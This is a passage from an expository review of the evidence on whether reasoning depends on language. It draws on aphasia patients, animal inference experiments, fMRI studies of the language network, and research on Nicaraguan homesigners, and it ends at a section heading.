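In a partly overlapping analysis of 60 people, Baldo and colleagues compared three tasks that require looking carefully at pictures. Stroke patients with aphasia scored 35% on arranging pictures into a story, while those without aphasia scored 61%. The scores were 49% and 69% for spotting what was missing from a drawing, and 81% and 84% for matching faces. After adjusting for the amount of brain damage and other factors, only the story task showed a statistically significant difference. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports reasoning, perhaps because people talk silently to themselves as they work. They add that people with aphasia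 did badly on the reasoning items of another test, Raven's Matrices, but better on items that only required completing a visual pattern.

The contrast between the picture tasks is weaker than it first appears. The groups differed by 26 percentage points on the story task and by almost 20 on the missing-part task, which is supposed to need less reasoning. By the test's age norms, more of the aphasic group were clearly impaired on the missing-part task (19%) than on the story task (14%).

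The more general reply is that a single stroke can damage neighboring systems. The multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that responds to many kinds of difficult task, partly borders on language areas. Damage to this network should impair difficult tasks such as card sorting with changing rules. Adjusting for the size of the damage does not solve the problem, because two injuries of equal size can destroy different areas. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that distinct but overlapping networks could explain their results.

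Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues tested this explanation in 2018 with 80 people who had damage to various parts of the brain. They estimated how much of each network the injury had destroyed. Damage to the multiple demand network predicted how much a person's ability to solve unfamiliar problems had declined, but damage to the language network did not. Language network damage did predict how many words people could produce in a given time, so the measure was sensitive enough to detect some effects of that damage.

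However, Baldo and colleagues have a good answer to the single cases. They argue that patients such as S.A. had lost grammar but still understood many words, and so perhaps kept their inner speech. The people who did worst at card sorting could not reliably match a word to a picture. P.H., who reasoned well about beliefs, also failed the card-sorting test. So reasoning may need words but not grammar. Varley and Siegal (2002) themselves proposed, in *Words, grammar, and number concepts*, that language gets its cognitive power from its vocabulary rather than its grammar.

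A 1973 experiment by Andrea Glass, Michael Gazzaniga and David Premack partly fills this gap. It involved seven people with global aphasia, which severely affects both understanding and speaking. The patients averaged only 54% on a test of matching words to pictures, but they could sort pictures into animals and plants, or edible and inedible plants. Over about a month of training, most also learned to use paper shapes as symbols for "same", "different" and "not", and to apply them to objects that had not been part of the training. These tasks are simpler than sorting cards by hidden rules, so the results do not fully answer Baldo and colleagues, but they show that people can compare and classify things with very little understanding of words.

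Arithmetic shows a similar difference between groups and individuals. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game-Based Approach to Re-Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026) notes that a high proportion of people with aphasia have substantial difficulty with numbers. In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025), damage to left-hemisphere language areas was associated with poor exact calculation, but only when the analysis did not control for the severity of each person's aphasia. Because the damage impaired language and calculation together, this kind of analysis cannot show whether calculation depends on language or only uses nearby brain areas. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2026) reviews a small study of 14 people with a progressive form of aphasia. They did worse with numbers than healthy people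 even after the researchers controlled for language, so language loss did not explain all of their difficulty.

### Sorting by a single feature

A more specific claim is that words help people attend to one property of an object and ignore the rest. A lemon, a canary and a yellow hat have little in common except their colour. To group them, a person must ignore that one is a fruit and another a bird, and keeping the word "yellow" in mind might help. Animals share so many features that people should be able to group them without the word "animal". If the claim is right, aphasia should impair sorting by a single feature more than sorting into broad categories.

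Several studies have found this pattern. In one, by Gary Lupyan and Daniel Mirman, the people who were worst at naming pictures had the most trouble. Koemeda-Lutz and colleagues reported in 1987 that people with aphasia had difficulty with both kinds of category. Their patients' performance also depended on whether the name of the category stayed in view, which suggests that the demands of the task matter as well as the kind of category.

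Benn, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, repeated Lupyan and Mirman's procedure with 11 people who had aphasia of varying severity. The participants were about 95% accurate on both kinds of category. The researchers then used an easier version, which showed one object at a time, to test five people who could name at most 11 of 60 pictures. As a group, these five did have more trouble with single-feature categories, as the hypothesis predicts.

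Benn and colleagues base their reply on two of the five people. One could name only one picture out of 60, yet scored 95% on single-feature categories and 96% on broad ones. The other named four pictures and scored 91% and 96%. The first is the more convincing case, because the second person's 91%, though not significantly different from the comparison groups' scores, was lower than the single-feature score of any of the 30 people in those groups. Even one person who sorts normally but can barely name anything is hard to reconcile with the claim that sorting by colour requires access to the word. But both people, like the men who calculated, could have kept some understanding of words they could not produce, so the result is less clear evidence against a role for words that people recognise but cannot say.

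### Intact language with impaired reasoning

The other half of the double dissociation is impaired reasoning in people whose language works. Fedorenko and colleagues say that people with genetic conditions such as Williams syndrome and Down syndrome have close to typical language despite intellectual disabilities. They also cite schizophrenia, which can disrupt reasoning while sparing language.

Williams syndrome is the most famous proposed example of language without reasoning. It results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7, and many people who have it speak fluently and with a rich vocabulary but struggle with everyday problems, and especially with spatial tasks such as copying a pattern of blocks. Early researchers described their language as intact, but in 1997 Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues found that people with the syndrome had difficulty understanding sentences with embedded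 clauses and, in French, applying grammatical gender to unfamiliar words. Their language is better than their spatial reasoning, but the syndrome is not a case of normal language without reasoning. Down syndrome is an even weaker example, because many people with it have more difficulty with grammar than one would expect from their other abilities.

Another problem with using these conditions is that they affect the brain from before birth, so language and reasoning may both develop in unusual ways, and a person may speak well by relying on memory more than most people do. Adults who developed normally but reason badly after an injury are better evidence. Fedorenko and colleagues report many such patients who appear to have full command of language. These cases, roughly the reverse of the aphasia cases, show fairly clearly that intact language does not guarantee good problem-solving, although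 problem-solving could still require language. Siegal (2001), in *Mind over grammar*, uses studies of deaf children to reach a similar conclusion about reasoning over beliefs.

### Few patients, spared tissue and earlier language

Most of the best evidence that Adams reviews comes from fewer than ten patients, and some of them, such as S.A. and P.R., appear in several studies. A few cases are enough to refute a universal claim, but they limit what we can say about people in general. Xie and Alanwar (2026) write in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* that arithmetic, algebra and reasoning about other minds remain in severe aphasia, but "can remain" would be more accurate, since many patients lose some of these abilities.

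Another possibility is that a patient's surviving language tissue does the reasoning. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* compares P.R.'s injury with a map of where language areas lie in 220 other people. The damage covers most, but not all, of the left-hemisphere areas that probably belonged to his language network, and the right hemisphere, which can understand some words, was largely unharmed. Scans of patients doing arithmetic have shown no large-scale reorganisation, according to Adams. If the men did reason in language, their remaining tissue must have been too damaged to distinguish a man killing a lion from a lion killing a man, but still able to supply the structure for nested brackets. That is possible, but the patients' scores provide no evidence for it.

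The most serious limitation of this evidence is still that all these patients grew up with language. Varley and colleagues acknowledge that grammar might provide a template for learning mathematics, so S.A. might never have learned to multiply without grammar.

### Animals that draw inferences

This problem doesn't arise with animals, because they have never had a language. But many animals learn quickly from rewards, so a good experiment has to show that an animal worked something out rather than repeating what had been rewarded before.

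In 2004 Josep Call hid food in one of two cups and let chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans listen while he shook the cups. When he shook only the empty cup, which made no sound, many apes chose the other one. They had apparently inferred that food would have rattled. In control tests the apes did not simply prefer noisy cups or avoid silent ones that had been moved, and they showed no sign of having learned to choose this way during the study.

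An ape could pass this test just by avoiding a cup that seems empty, without reasoning that the food is in one of the two cups and not in this one, so it must be in the other. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues distinguished these two possibilities in 2021 by testing monkeys with four cups. The experimenter hid one piece of food in cup A or B, and another in cup C or D, then showed that A was empty. B must then contain food, while C and D each have a 50% chance of containing it. An animal that only avoided A would choose B a third of the time. The monkeys chose B more often than that, as they should if they understood that food hidden in A or B must be in B when A is empty.

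In a 2006 experiment, Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tested whether rats reason about causes. The rats learned that a light came before a tone, and separately that the same light came before food. Later, some rats heard the tone without doing anything, while others produced it by pressing a new lever. Rats that only heard the tone looked for food, as if they inferred that the light had come on. Rats that produced it looked less often, as if they took the lever, rather than the light, to be its cause. Dominic Dwyer and colleagues objected that pressing a lever may interfere with searching for food. But when Blaisdell's rats had learned that a sound led directly to food, they searched as much after producing the sound themselves as after only hearing it, which interference alone would not explain.

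These experiments are strong evidence against the view that all inference needs language. They involve a few objects or events that the animal has just perceived, and actions that lead to food. They did not test long chains of reasoning, exact arithmetic with large numbers, or reasoning about situations that nobody has encountered. They also do not show that an animal can recognise that two quite different situations have the same structure, as a person does when comparing an atom to a solar system.

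Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that there is a deep break between human and animal minds in reasoning about such relations, and that it appears in nearly every area of thought. Baldo and colleagues cite work in which chimpanzees trained to use symbols solved problems better than untrained ones, probably because they had learned a token for an abstract relation such as "same". This suggests that symbols can help even without a natural language. But Penn and colleagues think the break is too deep for language or culture alone to explain. A chimpanzee that fails at an analogy lacks both language and a human brain, so we cannot tell from its failure which of the two it needed.

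## What brain scans show about language and reasoning

Animals and people with aphasia show that some reasoning is possible without language, but healthy adults might still use language for the same tasks. Researchers can test this with brain scans by finding the areas that process language in a healthy person and checking whether those areas become more active when the person reasons.

Most of this work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, more blood flows there, and the signal from that area rises a few seconds later. The scanner divides the brain into blocks called voxels, typically two to four millimetres across, and measures each one every couple of seconds.

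### Finding one person's language areas

The language network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left, that respond to the words and structure of language. Its exact position differs between people, so researchers map it in each person with a short task called a localiser. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, describe the standard version, which takes about twelve minutes:

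1. The participant reads sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords, such as "blunker", one item at a time, at just under half a second each.
2. For every voxel, the researchers subtract the response to nonwords from the response to sentences. Both conditions involve looking at letters and sounding them out, so the difference mainly reflects recognising words, working out structure and combining meanings.
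3. Within broad zones where many people have language areas, the researchers pick the 10% of voxels with the largest difference in this particular person.
4. They then measure how the chosen voxels respond while the same person does something else, such as a memory task.

The researchers choose the voxels using one half of the reading data and measure their response to sentences in the other half. Using the same half for both would let chance inflate the result. Even among a thousand voxels that only fluctuate at random, the hundred with the strongest responses would look like a language area.

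The areas that this task picks out respond to speech as well as print. Wolna and colleagues also had 86 people listen to passages from *Alice in Wonderland*, some of them too distorted to understand, and the same core areas responded more to the clear versions. Fedorenko and colleagues add that these areas respond to sign language and are active when people speak or write. The response is strongest for sentences, weaker for lists of unconnected words and weakest for nonwords, which suggests that the network handles both word meanings and sentence structure. This makes it a good place to look for verbal thinking, since most theories that give language a role in thought appeal to one or the other.

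Older studies usually lined up everyone's brains on a common template and averaged them. Suppose that at one point on the template, Ana has language tissue and Ben has tissue that responds to any hard task, and at a neighbouring point the reverse is true. In the average, both points respond moderately to both language and hard tasks, although neither person has tissue that responds to both. Wolna and colleagues found this blurring in real data when they compared responses to sentences with responses to a difficult memory task. In one part of the left temporal lobe, the difference was 1.39 when they used the same voxels for everyone and 2.80 when they used each person's most responsive voxels.

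Blurring has caused particular confusion about Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. The French physician Paul Broca announced in 1861 that this lobe was the seat of speech, and researchers have since connected the area with everything from grammar to working memory. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) mapped individual brains and found tissue specialised for language right beside tissue that responds to many kinds of difficult task. So activity in Broca's area during a logic puzzle does not show that the puzzle involved language.

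In the textbook account, Broca's area is responsible for producing language and Wernicke's area, in the left temporal lobe, for understanding it, with a bundle of fibres connecting the two. Fedorenko and colleagues think this account confuses language with speech. In their view, the areas that Broca and Carl Wernicke discovered plan the movements of speech and recognise its sounds, and neither is sensitive to meaning. Language itself depends on a more extensive network nearby, whose parts all contribute to both producing and understanding sentences. Early neurologists could easily miss this network because they studied brain injuries. Damage to a small, specialised area causes an obvious problem, but a small injury to an extensive network with similar parts does not usually cause severe or lasting loss.

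### Arithmetic, computer code and other minds

Fedorenko and colleagues report that mathematical problems produce no response in the language areas. These problems instead activate the multiple demand network, which lies on both sides of the brain. Damage to this network predicted a decline in people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Researchers usually locate the network with a memory task that involves no words. Squares light up in a grid of twelve, and the participant has to remember either four positions or eight. The areas that respond more strongly to eight positions also respond to arithmetic and many other demanding tasks, but not to ordinary reading and listening.

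Computer code is a more interesting test than arithmetic because it resembles language. Programmers read it, it contains words such as "if" and "for", and its parts nest inside one another as clauses do. But Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, found that understanding code depends mainly on the multiple demand network. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned 15 programmers with at least five years of experience. The areas that responded to code overlapped with those for formal logic, and to a lesser degree with those for mathematics, but were distinct from the language network. Their activity also differed between code that repeats a step ("for") and code that chooses between steps ("if"), so these areas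 seem to represent something about what a program does, and not only how hard it is to read.

Reasoning about what other people believe and want depends on another set of brain areas, called the theory of mind network. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, Paunov and colleagues (2022) scanned 43 people while they listened to stories or watched silent films and animations about characters' thoughts, or listened to a factual text. They measured how similarly activity in an area rose and fell across different people, since it should be similar if the area tracks the content. The theory of mind network tracked characters' thoughts with or without words, and tracked the factual text only weakly. The language network tracked speech more closely than silent film, even though viewers of a silent film have to work out what the characters are thinking.

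Fedorenko told Nautilus that people have other regions that help them reason about gravity. If so, the brain has no single thinking area to compare with the language network, and a result for arithmetic may not hold for logic.

### Rules, syllogisms and patterns in the scanner

Formal logic is where one might most expect thinking to use language, but the older evidence was inconclusive. One study compared logical inferences with inferences about who did what in a sentence, but its language task also required general mental effort, which made the comparison hard to interpret. Another claimed that logic did not involve language areas, but it included no language task. To get clearer evidence, Kean, Fung and colleagues scanned healthy adults and also tested two men with severe aphasia in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (PNAS, July 2026).

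The scanning half involved 29 adults, all native English speakers. Every participant did the localiser, and different subsets did three reasoning tasks.

The first task tested inductive reasoning by having 17 people discover hidden rules. They saw one list of numbers turn into another, for example [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to work out what would happen to the next list. The rule here might be to copy the last number to the front, or the largest, or the second. A list such as [8, 6, 3] would show which rule is right, because the answer would start with 3, 8 or 6 respectively. After eight such problems, participants saw the rule in a diagram and applied it to two more lists. Kean and colleagues compared brain activity during discovery and application, since both involve reading digits and entering an answer, but only discovery requires finding the rule.

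In the second task, 23 people judged syllogisms, which test deductive reasoning. Suppose that if a block is large, it is not yellow. Someone who learns that the block is large can conclude directly that it is not yellow, which is called modus ponens. Someone who learns that the block is yellow has to reason backwards to conclude that it is not large, which is called modus tollens. Participants were slower and less accurate at modus tollens. The two forms use almost the same sentences, so comparing them isolates the difficulty of the deduction. Half of the problems used invented words, as in "If the tep is ag".

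In the third task, 17 people looked at four geometric patterns and picked the one that did not belong. Hard problems required finding an abstract relation between the patterns, while in easy ones the odd pattern was obvious. Kean and colleagues call the task matrix reasoning and think it requires both induction and deduction.

The table shows the language network's response as a percentage change in the scanner signal. The p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

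| Comparison | People | Response in the first condition | Change in the second condition | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonwords, then sentences | 29 | 0.74 | +1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Applying a rule, then discovering one | 17 | 0.14 | +0.26 | 0.02 |
| Easy syllogisms, then hard ones | 23 | 1.94 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Easy patterns, then hard ones | 17 | −0.22 | +0.15 | 0.12 |

Discovering a rule raised activity in the language network by a statistically significant amount, but only about a sixth as much as sentences did. Even during discovery, the network's response was only 0.40 (0.14 + 0.26), lower than its response to meaningless strings of letters. Some participants may have described the rules to themselves ("reverse it"), but the scans cannot distinguish putting a rule into words from using words to find it.

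The result for matrices is not significant, but a study of 17 people could easily miss a small effect. The data are evidence that the language network contributes much less to these two tasks than to reading a sentence, not that it contributes nothing.

Kean and colleagues also found that the multiple demand network was more active when people discovered rules and when they solved hard patterns. Neither it nor the language network was more active for hard syllogisms than for easy ones, but a search of the whole brain found several other frontal and parietal areas that were. Fedorenko and colleagues had listed logical reasoning in 2024 among the tasks that engage the multiple demand network, but it now appears that only some logical reasoning does.

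### Two men who found the rules without language

One of the two patients was S.A., the retired police officer whose reasoning about causes and beliefs Varley and Siegal had tested in 2000. He was now 78, and an infection had damaged his left hemisphere more than thirty years earlier. The other, G.S., was 50 and had had a stroke two years earlier. Both had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal language areas. They scored at or below chance on tests of grammar, including sentences like the one about the man and the lion.

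The men did the number-rule task on paper. They saw up to 14 pairs of lists for each rule, and the researchers moved on once a participant answered four in a row correctly. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the men could also convey the rules with gestures or a sketch. This is evidence that they had grasped the rules and were not just guessing the next list from its resemblance to earlier ones.

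Forty people of similar age without brain damage did the same task, ten rules each. Kean and colleagues compared each patient with this group using a test designed for single cases:

t = (patient's score − controls' average) ÷ (controls' standard deviation × √((n + 1) ÷ n))

Here n is the number of controls. With n = 40 the square root is about 1.01, so t is roughly the number of standard deviations between the patient and the average control. The difference has to be about two standard deviations to count as significant, so the test alone would not detect a moderate impairment. But both men's p-values were above 0.499, so neither can have been more than about 0.7 standard deviations below the controls' average.

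Kean and colleagues tested matrix reasoning with a standard intelligence test in which one picture is missing from a pattern, and compared each man's score with published norms for his age. S.A. got 25 of 30 right, which is 2.3 standard deviations above average for his age. G.S. got 26 right, which is 1.8 above average for his. Both men may have been even better at these problems before their injuries, but they still did better than the great majority of people with normal language.

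Scans of healthy people make up for a weakness in the patient evidence. Patients' brains might have developed an unusual way of reasoning after the injury, so evidence from them cannot show how healthy people reason.

### What the comparison could have missed

fMRI is slow, and the language network might contribute to reasoning in bursts too brief to register. Kean and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest looking for such bursts with electrodes inside the brain, which record activity far more quickly. The patients limit how important the bursts could be. If discovering a rule depended on a fraction of a second of grammatical processing, S.A. and G.S. should have failed, unless their surviving language tissue was enough to supply it. Brief use of language could still make healthy people faster or more accurate.

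The syllogisms raise a different problem because participants had to read them to solve them. The language network responded almost as strongly to syllogisms (1.94) as to ordinary sentences of similar length (2.29). Because they found no effect of difficulty, Kean and colleagues infer that the network only works out what the sentences say, and that other areas then draw the conclusion. As a further clue, they point out that syllogisms with invented words produced about the same response as those with real words, although invented words normally weaken the response. Perhaps participants treated both "large" and the invented word "tep" as placeholders, and the language network extracted the structure and passed it to other areas.

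This account is plausible, but subtracting activity during easy syllogisms from activity during hard ones could hide a contribution from the language network. Easy syllogisms also require an inference, so a contribution that was equal in both would cancel out. Ordinary sentences contained no logic problem and produced at least as much activity in the language network as the syllogisms did, which counts against such a contribution. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be, because the sentences came from a separate task.

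A bigger gap is that the patients did no syllogisms, which they could not have understood, so the claim that people can reason deductively without language rests on the matrices. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that matrices are a less pure test of deduction, and they call for purely deductive tasks that do not use words. In their own scans, hard matrices engaged the multiple demand network and hard syllogisms did not. If the two tasks depend on different brain areas, success at one is little evidence of ability at the other. The evidence that language is not necessary is therefore strong for discovering rules but weaker for the kind of deduction that philosophers usually have in mind.

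The results also leave open what form the reasoning takes. Scans of this kind cannot show that there is a language of thought, although the paper's title includes the claim that "the language of thought is not natural language". Fedorenko favours the idea that thoughts resemble small computer programs that can handle probabilities. Kean and colleagues also discuss rival proposals, including Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, which predicts activity in brain areas for visual and spatial imagery. They leave testing these proposals against each other to future scanning studies.

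### The dispute over how widely language is spread

The scanning evidence all depends on having correctly identified the brain's language areas. In *The language network as a natural kind*, published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) argued that the core language areas form a genuine unit, strongly interconnected and selective for language. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) rejected this in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, a letter to the same journal. They found it implausible that the language network would understand anything if it were cut out, kept alive in a vat and fed text.

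Part of their objection is that the localiser is circular, because researchers define the network as whatever responds more to connected language than to scrambled language, and then report that it is selective for language. This would be a fair complaint if the network's response to sentences were the only finding. But the finding that matters for the debate about thought is that these voxels respond little during arithmetic or matrix problems, and choosing them because they respond to sentences does not produce that result.

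Researchers can also find the network without a localiser. Stanford's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* (2026) describes a study in which Cory Shain and Fedorenko analysed 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people. They looked for areas whose activity rises and falls together, whatever the person is doing. One of the resulting networks responded strongly to language and little else. When they discarded all data from language tasks, they still found a very similar network in each person. An earlier study, *Situating the left-lateralized language network* (2020), had also grouped areas by correlated activity. The language network it identified responded to meaningful sentences, while the networks right next to it responded very little or became less active.

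Drijvers and colleagues also object to averaging over different words as well as different people, so mapping individuals does not fully answer them. If someone hears 100 words in the scanner, five of which describe actions, five colours, five emotions, and so on, each group might activate its own distant region in addition to the usual language areas. A region that responds to only five of the words would have a very low average response across all 100 and fail the statistical test. The usual areas would pass because they respond to every word.

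Aliko, Franch and colleagues (2025), in *The entire brain, more or less, is at work*, looked for this pattern in earlier imaging studies, in scans of people watching films or listening to audiobooks, and in recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Activity appeared in the familiar language areas when they averaged over words, but throughout the brain when they separated the words by kind, such as nouns and verbs or words with different sensory associations. They conclude that the familiar areas are partly hubs, which coordinate changing connections with about 40% of the rest of the brain, and that these connections carry the linguistic information. Their role as hubs could explain why damage to these areas causes aphasia.

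Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev published a reply alongside the letter, and Wolna and colleagues have since used data from 772 people to test how far language extends in the brain. Besides the core areas on the left and their counterparts on the right, they found 17 areas that responded to both written and spoken language. Fourteen of these, including areas in the hippocampus and the cerebellum, responded more to language than to a hard memory task. So the critics were right that the usual map is too small, but all the language-selective areas together took up less than 5% of the brain's grey matter. That percentage depends partly on which voxels the researchers counted, but they report that selectivity falls steeply beyond those voxels.

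Wolna and colleagues accept that language can activate other regions. A horror story can engage the amygdala, which is involved in fear, and a description of a face can engage areas that recognise faces. They argue that neither is a language area, because a frightening film would also engage the amygdala and a photograph of a face would also engage the face areas. Aliko and colleagues would reply that such activity is part of understanding the word, and they cite evidence that some of it begins within 50 to 150 milliseconds, too early to be a later effect of having understood it. To some extent the two sides disagree about what to call language. If language includes everything that contributes to understanding a word, it overlaps with thought by definition, and no scan could separate them.

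The critics have a stronger point about everyday language. Reading isolated sentences in a scanner leaves out gestures, facial expressions and the other person in the conversation. A localiser based on such sentences finds areas that process words and grammar, the focus of most theories of verbal thinking, but it may miss areas involved in other uses of language. Kean and colleagues also measured only five core areas in the left hemisphere, so their scans do not show whether the newly found areas help with logic.

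This dispute affects the evidence from patients much less. S.A. and G.S. failed grammar tests and passed reasoning tests, and that is true whether their injuries destroyed a language network or the hubs of a system that extends across the brain.

### Separate systems that exchange information

Only two of the adults Kean and colleagues tested had aphasia. The researchers argue that aphasia as severe as theirs is rare, and that patients with milder aphasia would be less informative because they might be reasoning with whatever language they had left.

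They also warn against concluding that language and reasoning are unrelated. When someone hears a syllogism, the language network has to pass its structure to the areas that assess it. Ordinary conversation requires similar exchanges. Casto, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* that understanding a description involves building a rich mental model of the situation as well as extracting the surface meaning of the words. On this view, the network in the vat might well fail to understand a story, as Drijvers and colleagues suspect, and still be a distinct network with its own function.

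Words may also help with reasoning itself. Kean and colleagues suggest that people use them to store intermediate results, as they do with numerals or a Venn diagram. In some experiments, speaking aloud disrupts a task, but they doubt this shows that words do more than store results. They accept that language can help people acquire abstract concepts, including logical ones. Like the earlier patient studies, their study does not show whether a child could learn to reason without language. It also does not show whether the two systems are already separate in early childhood.

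## How words and language learning change human thinking

Evidence from adults who grew up with language does not rule out that learning a language transforms how a person thinks. Lupyan and colleagues argue that it does, because language supplies many of the concepts that people think with, and few people would arrive at those concepts alone. They do not hold that people think in English.

### Concepts that come with a vocabulary

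Lupyan and colleagues' main example is exact number. They argue that hardly anyone could invent words for exact quantities, but that once a community has them, children learn them along with the rest of the language. The same holds for thousands of other words, each marking a distinction that earlier speakers found useful. Words are also compact. "Cousin" means a child of a parent's brother or sister, and someone who knows the word can use that whole relation as one part of a longer thought, such as that Maria's cousin is also her landlord.

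A short description leaves things out. Xie and Alanwar report that describing a face in words can make it harder to recognise afterwards. They also cite an estimate that a common noun such as "penguin" has 10 to 30 meanings across a population, though each speaker assumes that others share their own. Learning a word therefore does not give everyone an identical concept, but the argument made by Lupyan and colleagues depends only on it leading people to notice roughly the same category.

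If learning a language changes how people think, people who grow up without one should lack some concepts that others find obvious. Adults who know a language should show smaller effects, such as learning a category faster when it has a name and doing worse at some tasks when they can't use words.

### Exact numbers above three

Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) use a theory by the psychologist Susan Carey, in which people and other animals can deal with quantities in two ways without words. One system keeps exact track of up to three objects. The other estimates larger quantities, and how well it can tell two of them apart depends on their ratio. Six-month-old infants can tell 16 dots from 8, for example, but not 12 from 8. Izard and colleagues found the same kind of estimation in newborns. After hearing sequences with a fixed number of syllables, the newborns looked longer at pictures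 with a matching number of objects, at least when the alternative was three times larger or smaller. Hyde (2017) notes that children remain limited in this way until they learn to count. Before then, they cannot reliably pick out or produce a set of a given size.

Some adults never learn to count because their language has no words for counting. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, are the best-known case. In 2008 Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Fedorenko and Edward Gibson found that the Pirahã word usually translated as "one" does not mean exactly one. When the researchers started with ten objects and took them away one at a time, speakers began using the word when as many as six were left.

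The researchers also laid out a row of objects and asked people to put down the same number. The Pirahã did this almost perfectly when they could see the first row. But when the researchers hid the row, or dropped the objects one by one into a can, people's answers were only roughly right. So they could match large sets exactly, but had no way to keep an exact number in mind. *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number* uses such evidence to argue that number words are a way to store and manipulate quantities.

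The Pirahã differ from Americans in much more than vocabulary, and they may seldom need an exact count. To separate language from culture, *Number without a language model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2011) studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29. They could not hear Spanish and had never had access to a sign language, so they communicated with hearing relatives and friends through gestures of their own. Such people are called homesigners. They had jobs, handled money, and could usually tell, for example, whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note.

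The researchers compared the homesigners with four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language. If lack of schooling or deafness caused any difficulty the homesigners had with number, one of these groups should have had it too. The experimenter, who knew no sign language, also explained the tasks to the American signers with the same gestures she used for the homesigners, which makes it unlikely that the homesigners misunderstood the tasks.

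| Task | Homesigners | Unschooled Spanish speakers | Deaf signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching sets of one to three | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Matching sets above three | 33% | 91% | 94% |
| Showing how many items were on a card, with too little time to count (sets above three) | 31% | 34% | 50% |

In the last row, where nobody could count, the Spanish speakers did about as badly as the homesigners, so their advantage in matching probably came from counting and not from being better at estimating quantities. With unlimited time to look at the cards, the homesigners improved only to 44%, though their answers were usually close. One of them, retelling a story with ten sheep, held up nine fingers.

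The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact size. In another task, the experimenter put objects in a box, held up the right number of fingers, and then either stirred the objects, added some, or removed some. The homesigners repeated the original gesture on 97% of trials when the number had not changed and never when it had. But they lacked a dependable way to find out and represent the new number.

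It is less clear which part of language would have provided this. According to a New Scientist report quoted in Discover, Elizabet Spaepen suspected the count list, the memorised sequence "one, two, three" that children recite well before they know what "four" means. Hyde and colleagues studied a case that supports her suspicion, a 13-year-old deaf boy who had received very little language since late infancy but had learned number words and was good at basic arithmetic. A count list may therefore be enough without the rest of a language. It is also the kind of tool Lupyan and colleagues have in mind, one that a culture developed and a child can learn in a few years.

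The boundary at three may be less sharp than Carey's theory suggests. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who were exposed to their first language late had difficulty even with small quantities that the exact system should handle. The adult homesigners matched such quantities well, so late exposure might only delay this ability.

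### False beliefs and spatial relations

Nicaragua also provides some of the best evidence on how language affects understanding of other minds. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. A school in Managua began with 25 deaf pupils in 1974 and had 251 by 1983, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. The pupils' gestures developed into a new sign language, and children who arrived later learned a richer form of it than the first pupils had.

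Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas used this difference in a study published in 2009. They showed signers picture stories in which a character held a false belief, and asked them to choose the right ending. The first pupils, by then adults in their twenties, did worse than signers about ten years younger and used fewer signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. When the researchers returned two years later, the older signers had picked up more of these signs and understood false beliefs better. Ordinary maturation does not easily explain an improvement at that age.

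Homesigners have even less language to learn from. Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola tested them in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2017). The homesigners matched the first pupils, and hearing adults with little schooling, at working out what someone else could see and at saying what a photograph showed after the real scene had changed. The photograph task has much the same logic as a false-belief task, since both concern something that no longer matches reality. Yet the homesigners did worse than the other groups on false-belief tasks, even though the researchers had kept the language demands low.

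Homesigners take part in normal social life, but watching other people every day was apparently not enough for them to pass the false-belief tasks. Lupyan and colleagues suggest this is because people mostly learn what others are thinking by being told. If so, language helps by supplying information, and people need not reason in it. However, the study cannot separate the effect of language from that of schooling, because the first pupils had both a language and an education. Some people in the comparison groups also failed the tasks.

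Language may help with spatial relations in a different way, by drawing attention to them. In 2013, Dedre Gentner and colleagues reported on deaf children in Istanbul who had no conventional language and did not use gestures for spatial relations. Each child saw a card hidden at the top, middle or bottom of one box and looked for a card in the same position in another. They did worse than hearing children who had matched them on a different cognitive test, but this could reflect many differences between the groups. Jeffrey Loewenstein and Gentner had earlier given a similar task to hearing preschoolers, who did better if the experimenter said "on", "in" or "under" while hiding the object than if she said "here". Because the researchers controlled which children heard the spatial words, the difference is much easier to attribute to those words.

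The deaf boy whom Hyde and colleagues studied had few spatial words. He could find his way by the shape of a room or by a landmark, but did very poorly when he had to combine the two, as in the task with the coloured wall. Adults with aphasia have been able to combine them. A single case is weak evidence, but the boy's difficulty fits the idea that language helps people learn to combine such information, even if they can later do it without language.

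### What infants infer before they speak

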